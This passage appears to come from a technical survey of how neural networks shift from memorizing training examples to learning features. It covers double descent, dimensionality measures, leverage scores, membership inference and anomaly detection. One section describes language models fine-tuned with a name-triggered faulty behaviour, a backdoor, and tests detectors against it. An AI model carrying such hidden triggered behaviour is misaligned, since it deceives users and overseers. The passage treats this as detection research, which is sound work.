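Training is unreliable at width 2, so Henighan and colleagues also varied the width and the number of examples together to check whether the bump appeared at other widths. They found regions where more data increased the test loss and regions where greater width did. At width 4, weaker weight decay and longer training both made the bump larger, and raising weight decay from 0.01 to 1.0 removed it.

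Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, explain the effect with linear regression, which predicts a target as a weighted sum of an input's entries. Let e be the list of residuals, the parts of the training targets that even the best possible weights would miss. The error on a new input x then contains the sum

Σ_r (1/σ_r) (x · v_r) (u_r · e).

The v_r are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, and the singular value σ_r measures how much the training inputs vary along v_r. The product u_r · e measures how closely the residuals follow that variation. If there are fewer examples than weights, the error has another term for directions in which no training input has a component.

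A term in the sum is large if the training inputs vary only slightly along some direction, the residuals line up with that variation, and the new input has a large component in that direction. For example, suppose a model has one weight and one training input, 0.1, with a residual of 0.1. The fitted weight is off by 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the prediction for a new input of 1 is off by 1, ten times the residual.

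Very small singular values are most likely when there are about as many examples as weights. The first few training inputs each cover a new direction well. Later ones mostly repeat directions already covered and add only a little variation along the last remaining ones. With many more examples than weights, every direction gets enough variation. Schaeffer and colleagues found that removing any one of the three conditions prevented the bump, both on synthetic data and on real data about life expectancy, housing and diabetes.

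The regression account fits the toy model in two respects. First, the network's targets are identical to its inputs and so contain no random noise, but two neurons cannot encode 10,000 features without error, and that error can serve as the residuals. Second, a penalty on large weights in regression keeps small singular values from dominating the error, which matches the effect of strong weight decay in the toy model.

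However, we cannot predict where the bump will be by counting parameters. A network of width 2 has 30,000 weights and biases, and each example supplies 10,000 target values, so the counts are equal at three examples, but the bump came at hundreds or thousands of examples.

Schaeffer and colleagues also question the dichotomy between datapoint features and generalizing features. With the training inputs as the columns of X, regression uses the matrix XᵀX, which compares examples, when there are fewer examples than weights, and XXᵀ, which compares input features, when there are more. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and solutions based on comparing examples often work well on new inputs. A later version of the tutorial on ICLR Blogposts calls the dichotomy "incorrect".

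This is a good objection to treating stored examples as proof of overfitting, but it does not affect the geometry. A polygon of examples and a pentagon of features still have different values of D_f and D_X.

### What determines when the transition comes

Jermyn's replication confirmed the three stages but found them at different training set sizes. The disorder began at about 100 examples instead of 700, and the pentagon appeared at 20,000 instead of 5,000. In between, the test loss rose as high as 5,000, so the typical error was about 70 times as long as the input. The biases peaked at about three times their size in the original networks. Jermyn got the same results in several runs and could not find the cause of the differences. Henighan and colleagues suspected an unnoticed difference in the training settings.

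Two averages help explain why the stages occur. Each feature is active in one example in a thousand, and about 1 percent of pairs of examples share a feature.

| Training examples (T) | m/T | Times each feature occurs | Other examples that share a feature with a given one | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.067 | 0.03 | 0.3 | Vectors longest (original networks) |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 | Disorder begins (Jermyn) |
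| 700 | 0.003 | 0.7 | 7 | Disorder begins (original networks) |
| 5,000 | 0.0004 | 5 | 50 | Pentagon appears (original networks) |
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | 20 | 200 | Pentagon appears (Jermyn) |

The exact polygon solution requires the training examples to be perpendicular to each other. In a training set of 30, most examples share no feature with any other. A typical example shares a feature with one other in a set of 100 and with seven others in a set of 700, by which point the polygon solution no longer fits the data.

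The overlaps do not explain why features take over when they do. Jermyn tested two explanations that Henighan and colleagues had suggested. According to one, features take over when the network can no longer fit all the examples into superposition, for instance because weight decay keeps the vectors too short. Stronger weight decay should then make features take over with fewer examples. But when Jermyn varied the weight decay, the jump in D_f stayed at the same number of examples.

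The other explanation is that a network can learn a feature only after the feature has appeared in several different combinations. If a feature occurs once, it always appears with the same nine or so others, and nothing in the data separates it from them. The transition should then depend on how often each feature has occurred, which is T(1 − S) times on average. Jermyn trained networks at very different sparsities and plotted D_f against this number. The curves lined up, with the transition at roughly 10 occurrences. It came at about 5 in the original networks and about 20 in Jermyn's own replication, so 10 is only a rough figure.

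Jermyn doubted that this explanation was complete. In wider networks the curves did not line up as well, and the largest D_f declined as the training set grew beyond the transition, which the explanation does not predict. The weight-decay test also does not rule out other limits on storage, such as numerical precision or the difficulty of training in two dimensions.

In Hobbhahn's smaller version of the experiment, with 1,000 features at a sparsity of 0.99, the bump in the test loss came at a tenth of the original number of examples. Each feature was ten times as frequent, so the result is consistent with Jermyn's explanation. But there were also a tenth as many features, and the replication alone cannot show which change moved the bump. Hobbhahn also found double descent with a different loss function and with a ReLU between the layers, which suggests that the effect does not depend on the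 details of the ReLU output model.

### Repeated examples

Real training sets contain duplicates, so Jermyn took training sets large enough for networks to learn generalizing features and repeated some of the examples. Two or three copies made little difference, but with more copies the networks stored the repeated example alongside the features. In one network with 30,000 training examples, an example that occurred five times replaced one of the five features. Each further repeated example replaced another feature. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and none of the features.

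Jermyn explained this by comparing how much the loss falls in each case. Let N be the number of features in the data and A the typical strength of an active one. A feature occurs in T(1 − S) examples, so learning it perfectly saves about A·T(1 − S). An example has N(1 − S) active features, so memorizing one that occurs R times saves about R·A·N(1 − S). Memorizing saves more when

R > T/N.

The sparsity cancels out, and we can get the same result by adding squared lengths. Each of the T training examples has a squared length of 1, so they total T, and each of the N features accounts for T/N on average. R copies of one example account for R. With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, an average feature accounts for 3 and five copies of an example account for 5, so memorizing the repeated example is more worthwhile than representing an average feature.

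The argument leaves out constant factors. In Jermyn's experiments, the line between memorized and unmemorized examples was at about

R = 0.4 · T/N

for large values of T/N. At low values, the networks needed more than T/N copies. The line cannot hold there in any case, because below T/N = 2.5 it would require less than one copy, and every example in the training set would count as memorized.

The data were noisy, perhaps because networks of width 2 are hard to train. The test for memorization was also rough, since Jermyn counted a repeated example as memorized if its dimensionality was among the top 0.1 percent. Some networks near the threshold memorized an example partway through training and then lost it. Similarly, with 10,000 examples and no repeats, some networks briefly learned generalizing features but lost them by the end of training.

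Jermyn used two set-ups, one with 10,000 features at a sparsity of 0.999 and one with 1,000 at 0.99. Both have ten active features per example, so T(1 − S) is always ten times T/N. The results therefore cannot show whether the threshold depends on the number of features or on how often each one occurs, and the claim that sparsity makes no difference remains untested.

### Denoising and diffusion models

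Later work has found similar transitions in networks that generate images. Zhang and colleagues found copies of five training faces in the weights of a small denoising network. When they trained one on 10,000 faces, the weights captured the main ways in which faces vary instead of individual faces. They proved that a solution of this kind exists when the data form well-separated clusters and there are far more examples than hidden units.

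They also proved that a single network can both store individual examples and represent clusters. If some clusters consist of copies of one example, there is a solution in which a separate hidden unit stores each copied example and the remaining units represent the other clusters. This resembles Jermyn's networks, where a repeated example took the place of a feature. The proofs concern local minima of the loss, so they show that such solutions exist but not that training always reaches them.

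Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide evidence from larger networks. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a model of fixed size memorized training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 images after enough training, but not sets of 10,000 to 50,000. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that smaller models reach the transition with smaller training sets because they can memorize less. It also describes spurious patterns that become more common around the transition and then rarer, somewhat like the disorder in the toy model.

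*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts when a model memorizes by comparing the training losses of two idealized denoisers, one that generalizes and one that has memorized part of the training set. Like Jermyn's argument, this approach weighs alternatives without analyzing the training process.

But the change may not be a single switch. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, solved a linear model whose inputs have d entries and found three separate changes. Memorization, measured by the similarity between an output and the closest training example, starts at 1 for a single example. Without regularization it then falls as √(2 ln T / T), which is about 0.3 at 100 examples, however large d is. When T becomes comparable to d, two models trained on different examples gradually begin to produce the same outputs.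 The models recover the main factor behind the data in a sharp jump at

T = d/β²,

where β is the strength of that factor. The jump can come before or after the models agree. Maillard and Goldt found the same separation between gradual agreement and a sharp jump in diffusion models trained on photographs of faces.

In the toy model, too, D_X departs from m/T well before D_f jumps. This is another reason to treat the two changes as separate events and not to infer that the network has learned the features just because the polygon has disappeared.

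### Language models

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information language models store about their training data. They began with random sequences, which have no shared structure to learn. GPT-style models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each sequence contained 704 bits (64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048), so a model with a million parameters could store about 5,000 of them.

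With real text, the models memorized until they reached this capacity. Memorization of individual sequences then declined as the training set grew, and the models began to do better on new text. The test loss showed double descent, with the transition occurring when the information in the training set exceeded their capacity.

These results support the claim that models shift from storing examples to representing shared structure, but they suggest a different cause. Morris and colleagues attribute the shift to the model running out of storage, so larger models make it later. Jermyn attributes it to features having occurred often enough, regardless of network size. Jermyn's evidence is strongest for width 2 and weaker for wider networks, so the ten-occurrence rule may not apply to large models.

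Some evidence suggests that frequency matters in language models as well. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country. For each kind, they tested whether one linear map, plus a constant, could turn the model's representation of the subject ("France") into that of the answer ("Paris"). Such a map consistently worked once the subjects and answers had occurred together often enough on average, regardless of how far into training this happened. The threshold was about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B.

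These thresholds are at least a hundred times higher than Jermyn's value of ten, but they concern maps between representations rather than single feature vectors, so the numbers are not directly comparable. With only three models, Merullo and colleagues could not establish how the threshold depends on model size, although the smaller OLMo model needed more occurrences.

The best parallel to Jermyn's repeated examples is *Hubble*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training text of language models, repeating each up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion. Memorization depended on how frequent a text was relative to the whole training set, as in the condition R > T/N. Two training set sizes are too few to show that the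 threshold grows in exact proportion to T.

Wei and colleagues also found two effects that Jermyn's formula does not include. Models with 8 billion parameters memorized texts after fewer copies than models with 1 billion. The final model had forgotten the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter of training, and it remembered more when they came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. The toy networks used the whole training set for every update, so the order of examples could not affect them.

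Repetition can also produce double descent in language models. Anthropic's *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) found that when a small fraction of the training text is repeated many times and the rest is unique, the test loss can rise midway through training. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because training stops early. A smooth test loss therefore doesn't rule out a change from stored examples to features.

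Most of this later work measures memorization through a model's outputs or losses and does not compute D_f or D_X. One exception is *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025), which computed feature dimensionality in the first layer of a network trained on 20,000 examples, enough for it to learn features. Most values were near zero and a few were larger, much like the pentagon stage of the toy model. According to the paper, this pattern is hard to validate because the relevant input features are generally unknown outside toy models.

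## Maximal data dimensionality: finding the direction that singles an example out

D_X can miss a memorized example. It measures how much other examples overlap with the example's own hidden vector, which may combine a direction that only this example uses with features that many others also activate. For instance, a network that has memorized an odd-looking 7 probably still responds to the strokes it shares with ordinary 7s.

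Suppose that a layer of width 2 has 100 training examples. All of them activate a shared feature on the first axis at strength 1. One example also has a component of 1 on the second axis, which no other example uses. Its hidden vector is (1, 1), and the other 99 are (1, 0). Along the direction of (1, 1), the special example has a squared projection of 2 and each of the others has 1/2, so

D_X = 2 / (2 + 99/2) ≈ 0.039.

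The others have a D_X of 0.01. If the shared feature is three times as strong, the special example's hidden vector is (3, 1) and the others' are (3, 0). The special example's D_X then drops to 0.012, barely more than that of the others, even though the second axis still separates it perfectly from them because only its vector has a nonzero second component.

### Searching over all directions

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2023 paper, proposed a remedy in a comment that Henighan and colleagues published with their results. Instead of fixing the direction in advance, Olah takes the one that is most favorable to the example:

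D_max = sup_v (v · h_i)² / Σ_j (v · h_j)².

The maximal data dimensionality of example i, D_max, is the supremum of the ratio, the largest value it reaches over all vectors v for which the denominator is not zero. Olah writes it as D*, which Elhage and colleagues had used for the dimensions per feature. The direction of h_i is one of the candidates, so D_max is never smaller than D_X. For the special example above, v = (0, 1) gives a D_max of 1, however strong the shared feature is.

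Olah made the change because features in real networks are unlikely to be perpendicular, and even a memorized example probably activates some generalizing features. The supremum measures the example along the direction in which it stands out most, so it can leave out those generalizing features.

### A closed form

The maximum has an exact formula, so it doesn't require a separate search for each example. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors, and let G = HHᵀ. The denominator is then vᵀGv.

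Let R be the symmetric square root of G, so that RR = G. Since h_i is one of the columns of H, it lies in the space that R maps onto, and RR⁺h_i = h_i. We can therefore write v · h_i as (Rv) · (R⁺h_i), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(v · h_i)² ≤ (vᵀGv)(h_iᵀG⁺h_i).

Dividing by vᵀGv shows that the ratio is at most h_iᵀG⁺h_i for any v. The vector v = G⁺h_i reaches this limit, because v · h_i and vᵀGv are then both equal to h_iᵀG⁺h_i. Hence

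D_max = h_iᵀ(HHᵀ)⁺h_i.

This maximum is the example's leverage score, which also appeared in the bound on feature dimensionality, but here it is computed from hidden vectors instead of feature vectors. *Computation and Applications of Euclidean and Normed Representations of Massive Data* (2026) lists the equality between leverage scores and this maximum as a well-known fact.

Neither Olah's comment nor Marius Hobbhahn's follow-up experiments use the formula. Hobbhahn searched for the best v by gradient-based optimization, which took about five hours for 50,000 images one at a time and about a minute in parallel. Searches that had not converged gave curves that looked meaningful but led to wrong conclusions. Stopping a search early makes the values too low, because the search approaches the maximum from below. The closed form avoids this problem and requires only one matrix inversion for the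 whole training set.

### Fixed total, values of 1, and invariance

Like those of features, the leverage scores of examples add up to the rank of the matrix, and each lies between 0 and 1, as *Efficient Data-Driven Leverage Score Sampling Algorithm for the Minimum Volume Covering Ellipsoid* (2024) explains. The mean D_max is therefore

rank(H) / T.

Unlike the mean of D_X, the mean of D_max cannot fall below this value. The mean of D_max therefore provides no information about memorization beyond the rank and the number of examples, and only the distribution of D_max values can be informative.

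On Olah's advice, Hobbhahn checked for convergence by comparing the total with the number of neurons that were active on at least one image. The two numbers are equal unless some neuron's activations are a linear combination of other neurons' activations, in which case the rank is lower.

An example has a D_max of 1 exactly when some direction is perpendicular to all the other hidden vectors but not to its own vector, h_i. Such a direction exists if and only if h_i is not a linear combination of the others. If all the hidden vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples, every example has a D_max of 1. With 500 images in a layer of 512 units, D_max could easily be 1 for every image, whether or not the network has memorized it.

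The opposite problem arises when a network memorizes far more examples than it has dimensions. The D_max values sum to at most m, so at most 2m examples can have a D_max of 1/2 or more. In the toy model's regular polygons, D_max equals D_X, so thirty memorized examples in a plane each have a D_max of 2/30, or about 0.067, and none stands out. Repeating an example also lowers its D_max, by the same formula as for D_X.

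Hobbhahn applied D_max to a smaller version of the toy experiment. Roughly as expected, the curves were high and flat for small training sets and lower and sloping for large ones. The drop in height follows from the formula for the mean, so the evidence that the networks had stopped treating all examples alike is the slope.

The maximum, D_max, does not change if we replace every hidden vector h by Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. This is because v · (Ah) = (Aᵀv) · h, and Aᵀv runs through all possible vectors as v does. In the example with 100 hidden vectors, tripling the first axis reduced D_X from 0.039 to 0.012, but D_max stayed at 1.

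For the same reason, D_max does not depend on how strong a private direction is. An example with hidden vector (1, 0.001) among 99 copies of (1, 0) also has a D_max of 1. A difference that small might not affect the network's output, and might even be a rounding error. It therefore makes sense to check the size of the component that singles an example out, just as a high D_f needs to be read together with the length of the feature vector.

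### The link to Gaussian likelihood and Mahalanobis distance

Olah remarked that D_max is closely related to the log-likelihood of the examples under a Gaussian (a multivariate normal distribution) fitted to the activations. The closed form makes the relation precise. A Gaussian with mean zero has the fitted covariance matrix G/T. If this is invertible, the log-likelihood of h_i is

c − ½ h_iᵀ(G/T)⁻¹h_i = c − (T/2) D_max,

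where c is the same for every example. Sorting examples from high to low D_max is thus the same as sorting them from least to most likely under this Gaussian.

Usually one also fits the mean, and the score is then the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean relative to the spread of the data in each direction. *Numerical considerations and a new implementation for ICS* (2022) proves that this squared distance equals T − 1 times the point's leverage score, computed after subtracting the mean from the data.

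ReLU activations are never negative, so their mean is not zero and D_max differs from Mahalanobis distance. In a wide layer, though, the difference is small on average. Apart from a constant 1/T, fitting a mean changes leverage in the same way as adding an entry of 1 to every hidden vector. The extra entry raises the rank by at most 1 and cannot lower any example's score, so the increases add up to at most 1. In a layer of 512 units, the scores themselves add up to about 512. Results about Mahalanobis distance should therefore usually carry over to D_max, provided both are computed on the same examples.

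For decades, statisticians have used leverage scores to find unusual data. The review *Randomized algorithms for matrices and data* (2011) describes points with large scores as especially influential in determining a least-squares fit. *Perturbations of Christoffel-Darboux kernels. I* (2018) gives a score close to 1 as the usual criterion for an outlier.

### The MNIST experiments

Olah tested D_max on a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Nobody knows what features such a network has, but calculating D_max requires only the training examples.

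Most images had about the same D_max, with a few outliers at either end. The highest values were almost 100 times the typical one, and those images tended to look strange. Olah was tempted to regard them as memorized special cases but called the evidence "far from conclusive".

The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so the mean D_max was at most 512/60,000, or 0.0085. A value 100 times as high would be 0.85, so if the typical value was close to the mean, the most extreme images each had most of a dimension.

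Hobbhahn repeated the test with 50,000 images and found a similar curve. The mean D_max is about 512/50,000, or 0.010, assuming nearly full rank. If the hidden vectors were drawn at random from a single Gaussian, D_max would have a standard deviation of about 0.0006, and nearly all values would fall between 0.008 and 0.013, so chance alone would not produce outliers like those in the MNIST networks. But this only shows that the hidden vectors are far from Gaussian, which could be due to the images rather than anything the network has learned.

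Some of the variation did come from a simple property of the images. Olah had scaled every image to length 1 because the measure otherwise gives high scores to thick digits with many bright pixels, as Hobbhahn's plots without this step show. Hidden vectors can still differ in length when the images are scaled, and lengthening one while leaving the others unchanged raises its score.

Hobbhahn also compared the digits and found that ones tended to have lower values than zeros, and eights lower than fives. Ones look much alike, so it makes sense that few of them have a direction that the rest do not share.

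The next table lists Hobbhahn's results under different training conditions. The comparison of widths used 5,000 images to save time. The right-hand column gives what we can infer from the formula alone.

| Condition | What Hobbhahn found | What the formula implies |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Nearly identical curves and similar orderings | The mean stays the same if the rank does |
| Width | Similar shape, with higher values in wider layers | The mean rises in proportion to the rank |
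| Number of images | Flatter in the middle for larger training sets | The mean falls as 1/T |
| Weight decay | Almost no effect | Shrinking all hidden vectors equally has no effect |
| Amount of training | Almost no effect, even compared with an untrained network | The mean stays the same if the rank does |

Hobbhahn compared orderings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two networks rank the images identically and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.87 for every pair of networks that differed only in their random seed. For networks of different widths, it was higher the closer the widths were. The formula does not imply either result, because a fixed total does not determine which images have the high values.

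The low end of the curves varied more between seeds. The lowest values were about 0.01 with one seed and about 0.0001 with another, although both networks classified every training image correctly. Hobbhahn suspected a fault in the implementation or a quirk of the measure. Unfinished searches are a plausible cause, since they make values too low, and recomputing D_max with the closed form would show whether they are.

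### Where the misclassified digits lie

Hobbhahn expected misclassified training images to have low D_max, assuming that the network had not learned them. But when the images were ranked by D_max, the errors were spread almost evenly across the ranking. In networks trained for only 1 to 40 iterations, errors were somewhat more common among images with high D_max.

This is less puzzling if we think of D_max as a leverage score. The formula uses the hidden vectors but no labels or outputs, so D_max doesn't measure whether the network classifies an image correctly. A high value means that the image produces an unusual hidden vector. Unusual images are often hard to classify, and the network may well take longer to learn them.

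An image may have a low D_max because many others activate the same features or because it hardly activates the layer. For example, a hidden vector of zero has a D_max of 0. Hobbhahn found images with very similar features near the right-hand end of the curve, but some very odd ones at the extreme right. Weak activation could explain the odd ones, although Hobbhahn did not report the lengths of their hidden vectors.

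### Curves that exist before training

The curves barely changed during training, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the memorization reading. The orderings were also very similar, even between trained networks and a randomly initialized one. In another run, Hobbhahn measured D_max after each of the first ten batches of 500 images and again found almost no change.

A reader of these results objected that a shape already present at initialization is not evidence about the trained network. A random network has not memorized any images, so if an image has a high D_max in that network, a high value after training is not evidence of memorization. The objection also applies to the agreement between seeds, because two networks with different random weights may rank the images alike only because the same images are unusual.

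Because D_max is invariant, it can stay stable even when the network learns a great deal. Training could make one direction in the hidden layer a thousand times stronger and another a thousand times weaker without changing D_max for any image. We therefore cannot conclude from the curves that the hidden layer stayed as it was.

But this invariance makes D_max less useful for detecting memorization, because a network might memorize an image by strengthening a faint direction that already singled it out, which would leave D_max unchanged. So the invariance counters the claim that the network learned nothing, but it doesn't answer the objection to the measure.

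It also explains only part of the stability. The hidden layer in Hobbhahn's classifier computes ReLU(W₁x + b₁). If training multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, its activations scale by the same factor, which is a linear change and does not affect D_max. But if training changes the direction of the neuron's weight vector, a different set of images activates it, and in general no linear map of the old hidden vectors can reproduce the new ones. Training could therefore have reordered the images. It mostly did not in these small networks on this easy dataset, but this may not hold elsewhere.

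An unusual hidden vector in an untrained layer can still matter later, because the output layer can do the memorizing. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, use a classical identity from linear regression that shows how. Let e_i be the error on example i when the fit includes it, and e_−i the error when the fit leaves it out. Then

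e_i = (1 − ℓ_i) e_−i,

where ℓ_i is the leverage score. If we fit a linear output layer to fixed hidden vectors by least squares, ℓ_i is D_max. Including an image with a D_max of 0.01 reduces the error on it by 1 percent. At 0.85 the reduction is 85 percent, and at 1 the output layer fits the image exactly, even if its label is wrong. MNIST classifiers are not trained by least squares, so for them the identity is only a guide.

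On this reading, D_max measures how easily a linear output layer could memorize an example, given its hidden vector. It does not measure whether the network has done so. A direct test of memorization compares networks trained with and without the example. *APEX* (2026) describes such a score, introduced by Feldman and Zhang in 2020:

mem(i) = P(correct on i | i in the training set) − P(correct on i | i left out).

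If 95 percent of networks classify an image correctly when trained on it, but only 30 percent do when trained without it, its leave-one-out memorization score is 0.65. An odd-looking image that networks classify correctly either way scores about 0, although it may well have a high D_max. Examples with high memorization scores tend to be atypical, so the two measures may be correlated. But computing the memorization score requires training many networks, while D_max requires only one.

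One control for the initialization problem that takes little compute is to calculate D_max on the untrained network as well and look for images whose value rose during training. Training would at least have caused that rise. By the argument above, though, an image could still be memorized even if its D_max did not rise.

### Memorized and mislabeled examples in later work

Dorseuil and colleagues combined leverage with the error on each example to predict membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given example was in a model's training set. The attack works best on examples whose loss would be much higher if the model had not trained on them. For linear regression, the identity gives this difference exactly:

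e_−i² − e_i² = e_i² (2ℓ_i − ℓ_i²) / (1 − ℓ_i)².

Leaving out an example with a training error of 0.1 would raise its squared error by 0.03 if its leverage is 0.5, but by only 0.0002 if its leverage is 0.01. If the training error is zero and the leverage is below 1, the squared error doesn't change, so this difference reveals little about an example that has unusual features but fits the general pattern.

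For deep networks, Dorseuil and colleagues applied approximations of this formula to the last layer. In classifiers, their version of leverage also weights examples by how uncertain the prediction is, so it differs from D_max. They trained 200 further models per task and attacked them to find the 1 percent of examples most at risk, then checked how many of these were among the 5 percent that their score ranked highest. Random guessing would find 5 percent of them.

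| Task and model | Training loss alone | Leverage combined with error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, small convolutional network | 54% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-20 | 24% | 37% |
| Blood cell images, classifier on DINOv2 features | 74% | 90% |
| California house prices, multilayer network | 52% | 75% |
| Movie review sentences, linear classifier on BERT | 11% | 8% |

The combined score did better than the loss in seven of the eight settings they tried. The exception was the linear classifier on BERT, a language model whose weights they kept fixed. They did not test leverage alone, so the results support using it only as part of a measure of memorization. They stress that their score estimates how exposed an example is across many training runs, not how far one model has memorized it. This fits the MNIST finding that D_max depends more on the images than on the random seed.

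Labels matter even more for finding mislabeled data. If someone has labeled an ordinary 1 as a 7, its hidden vector probably lies among those of the other 1s. Its D_max may therefore be low, because it is unusual only compared with the other examples labeled 7.

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, therefore fit a separate Gaussian to each class. They project the features from just before the classifier of a network trained on medical images onto a few directions, one of which joins the means of the two classes. Since some labels are wrong, they estimate the Gaussians in a way that tolerates outliers. If an example's features are much more likely under the other class than under its given one, they flag the label as an error. On several datasets, this method found markedly more errors than established methods without losing precision. In one case,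 fine-tuning the network on the corrected labels reduced its test errors by 33.8 percent.

### Detecting anomalies in new inputs

Olah suggested that D_max might also serve mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to recognize when a model produces an output for a different reason than usual. This means scoring inputs that were not in the training set. If s = hᵀG⁻¹h is the score of a new hidden vector against the old ones, adding the vector to the set would give it a D_max of

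s / (1 + s).

The score s has no upper limit, but it ranks new inputs in the same order as D_max would if we added each of them separately.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the closely related Mahalanobis distance on two language models. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. They fitted the distance to the activations on easy Alice-like prompts, then used it to try to pick out the Bob-like prompts among harder questions with new names.

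They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely between tasks. Across all the detectors they tried on Llama, the mean was 0.93 for addition but 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment, even though the model had learned the faulty behavior on the last two tasks. No detector worked on every model and task.

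An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. For nearly every task, detection was as easy or easier in that version than with the larger set of names. Johnston and colleagues think this supports their suspicion that detectors had been picking up the name itself. An unusual hidden vector may therefore reflect an unusual word in the prompt rather than an unusual way of arriving at the answer, and neither Mahalanobis distance nor D_max distinguishes the two.

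Differences in vector length cause problems here, as they did with the thick digits. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced the uneven performance of Mahalanobis detectors on image models to large variations in hidden vector length. Scaling every vector to length 1 consistently improved detection of unfamiliar images across 44 models. Scaling the hidden vectors, rather than the inputs as Olah did, removes the differences in length at the point where the score is computed.

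Some anomalies make hidden vectors look more normal. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) altered recordings of brain activity in several ways and tried to detect the changes. Among comparable methods, Mahalanobis distance did best when the recordings were resampled or their channels shuffled. It did worse than guessing on recordings that had passed through a high-pass filter, which removes slow fluctuations. The filtered recordings must therefore have tended to lie closer to the class means than the originals, so flagging unusually high scores would have missed most of them.

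Superposition could also hide anomalies, as Olah warned. Suppose a layer of 512 units handles 10,000 special cases, each with its own hidden vector. Their D_max values can average at most about 0.05, even if the other training examples use none of the layer's dimensions. A few special cases could still have values near 1, but most would have to share their directions with many others.

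## Measuring feature dimensionality in networks whose features are unknown

Anyone who has a network and its training data can compute D_X and D_max, because the formulas use only the examples' hidden vectors. Computing D_f requires the vector of every feature the layer represents. In a toy model these vectors are the columns of W, but nobody has a complete list of them for a real network.

Each feature adds a squared projection to the denominators of the others, so leaving one off the list can never lower the others' scores. If we knew only two of three features arranged in a triangle, we would calculate 0.8 for each instead of 2/3. Listing a feature twice lowers its score, from 1 to 1/2 if it is orthogonal to all the others.

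### Token vectors in the output layer

The last layer of a language model contains a ready-made list of vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with the final hidden vector is that token's score as the next token. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats the tokens as features and these vectors as their feature vectors. A vocabulary typically has more than 50,000 tokens, but the vectors have only a few thousand dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal.

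One study examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. It scaled every token vector to length 1 and computed the overlaps between all pairs. The mean squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the model's width.

Liu and colleagues did not report D_f, but the overlaps put limits on its mean. If n unit vectors have a mean squared overlap of q, the denominators of D_f average 1 + (n − 1)q, and therefore

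1 / (1 + (n − 1)q) ≤ mean D_f ≤ m/n.

With 50,000 tokens, a width of 768 and q equal to 1/m, the limits are 0.0151 and 0.0154. If q were 2/m, the lower limit would be 0.0076. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so a mean between 0.0151 and 0.0154 would not show that training had arranged the tokens in any particular way. The measured overlaps were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line to them.

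Liu and colleagues concluded that language models are in "strong superposition", meaning that the layer represents all the features and lets them overlap. Their evidence was that no token vector had a length of zero. In the ReLU output model, a zero vector means that the network has dropped the feature. In an output layer, however, a token with a zero vector would always get a score of 0, which may be higher than the scores of more plausible tokens. Giving even a useless token a nonzero vector can therefore reduce the training loss, because its score can then be negative. Liu and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the strong superposition they found, but it also makes nonzero lengths weaker evidence that the layer represents a token well.

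They found more indirect support in how the loss depends on width. In their version of the ReLU output model, they used weight decay to control how many features the network kept. When it kept all of them, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, at the same rate as the squared overlaps. When it kept only the most frequent ones, the rate depended on how quickly the frequencies declined. In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91 (standard error 0.04 on the exponent). But wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit does not isolate the effect of width. Shi and colleagues consider the connection empirical and its mechanism not yet established.

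The list of tokens is also narrow. It covers what the model can output next but has no vector for a topic or a tone.

### Tasks with known features

Another option is to design the task so that the features are known in advance. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained small classifiers on lists of true and false values. The network has to decide whether a list satisfies a formula such as

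(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈) or …

Each variable occurs in only one clause, so Kong and colleagues counted each clause as one feature. They computed each clause's capacity, which is the same quantity as D_f, and added up the capacities.

They wanted to know whether a network improves if it has more neurons but the same number of nonzero weights. They took a trained network with eight hidden neurons, split each neuron into two or four, and divided its input connections among the parts. In one version they kept the four variables of a clause together, and in the other they divided the connections at random.

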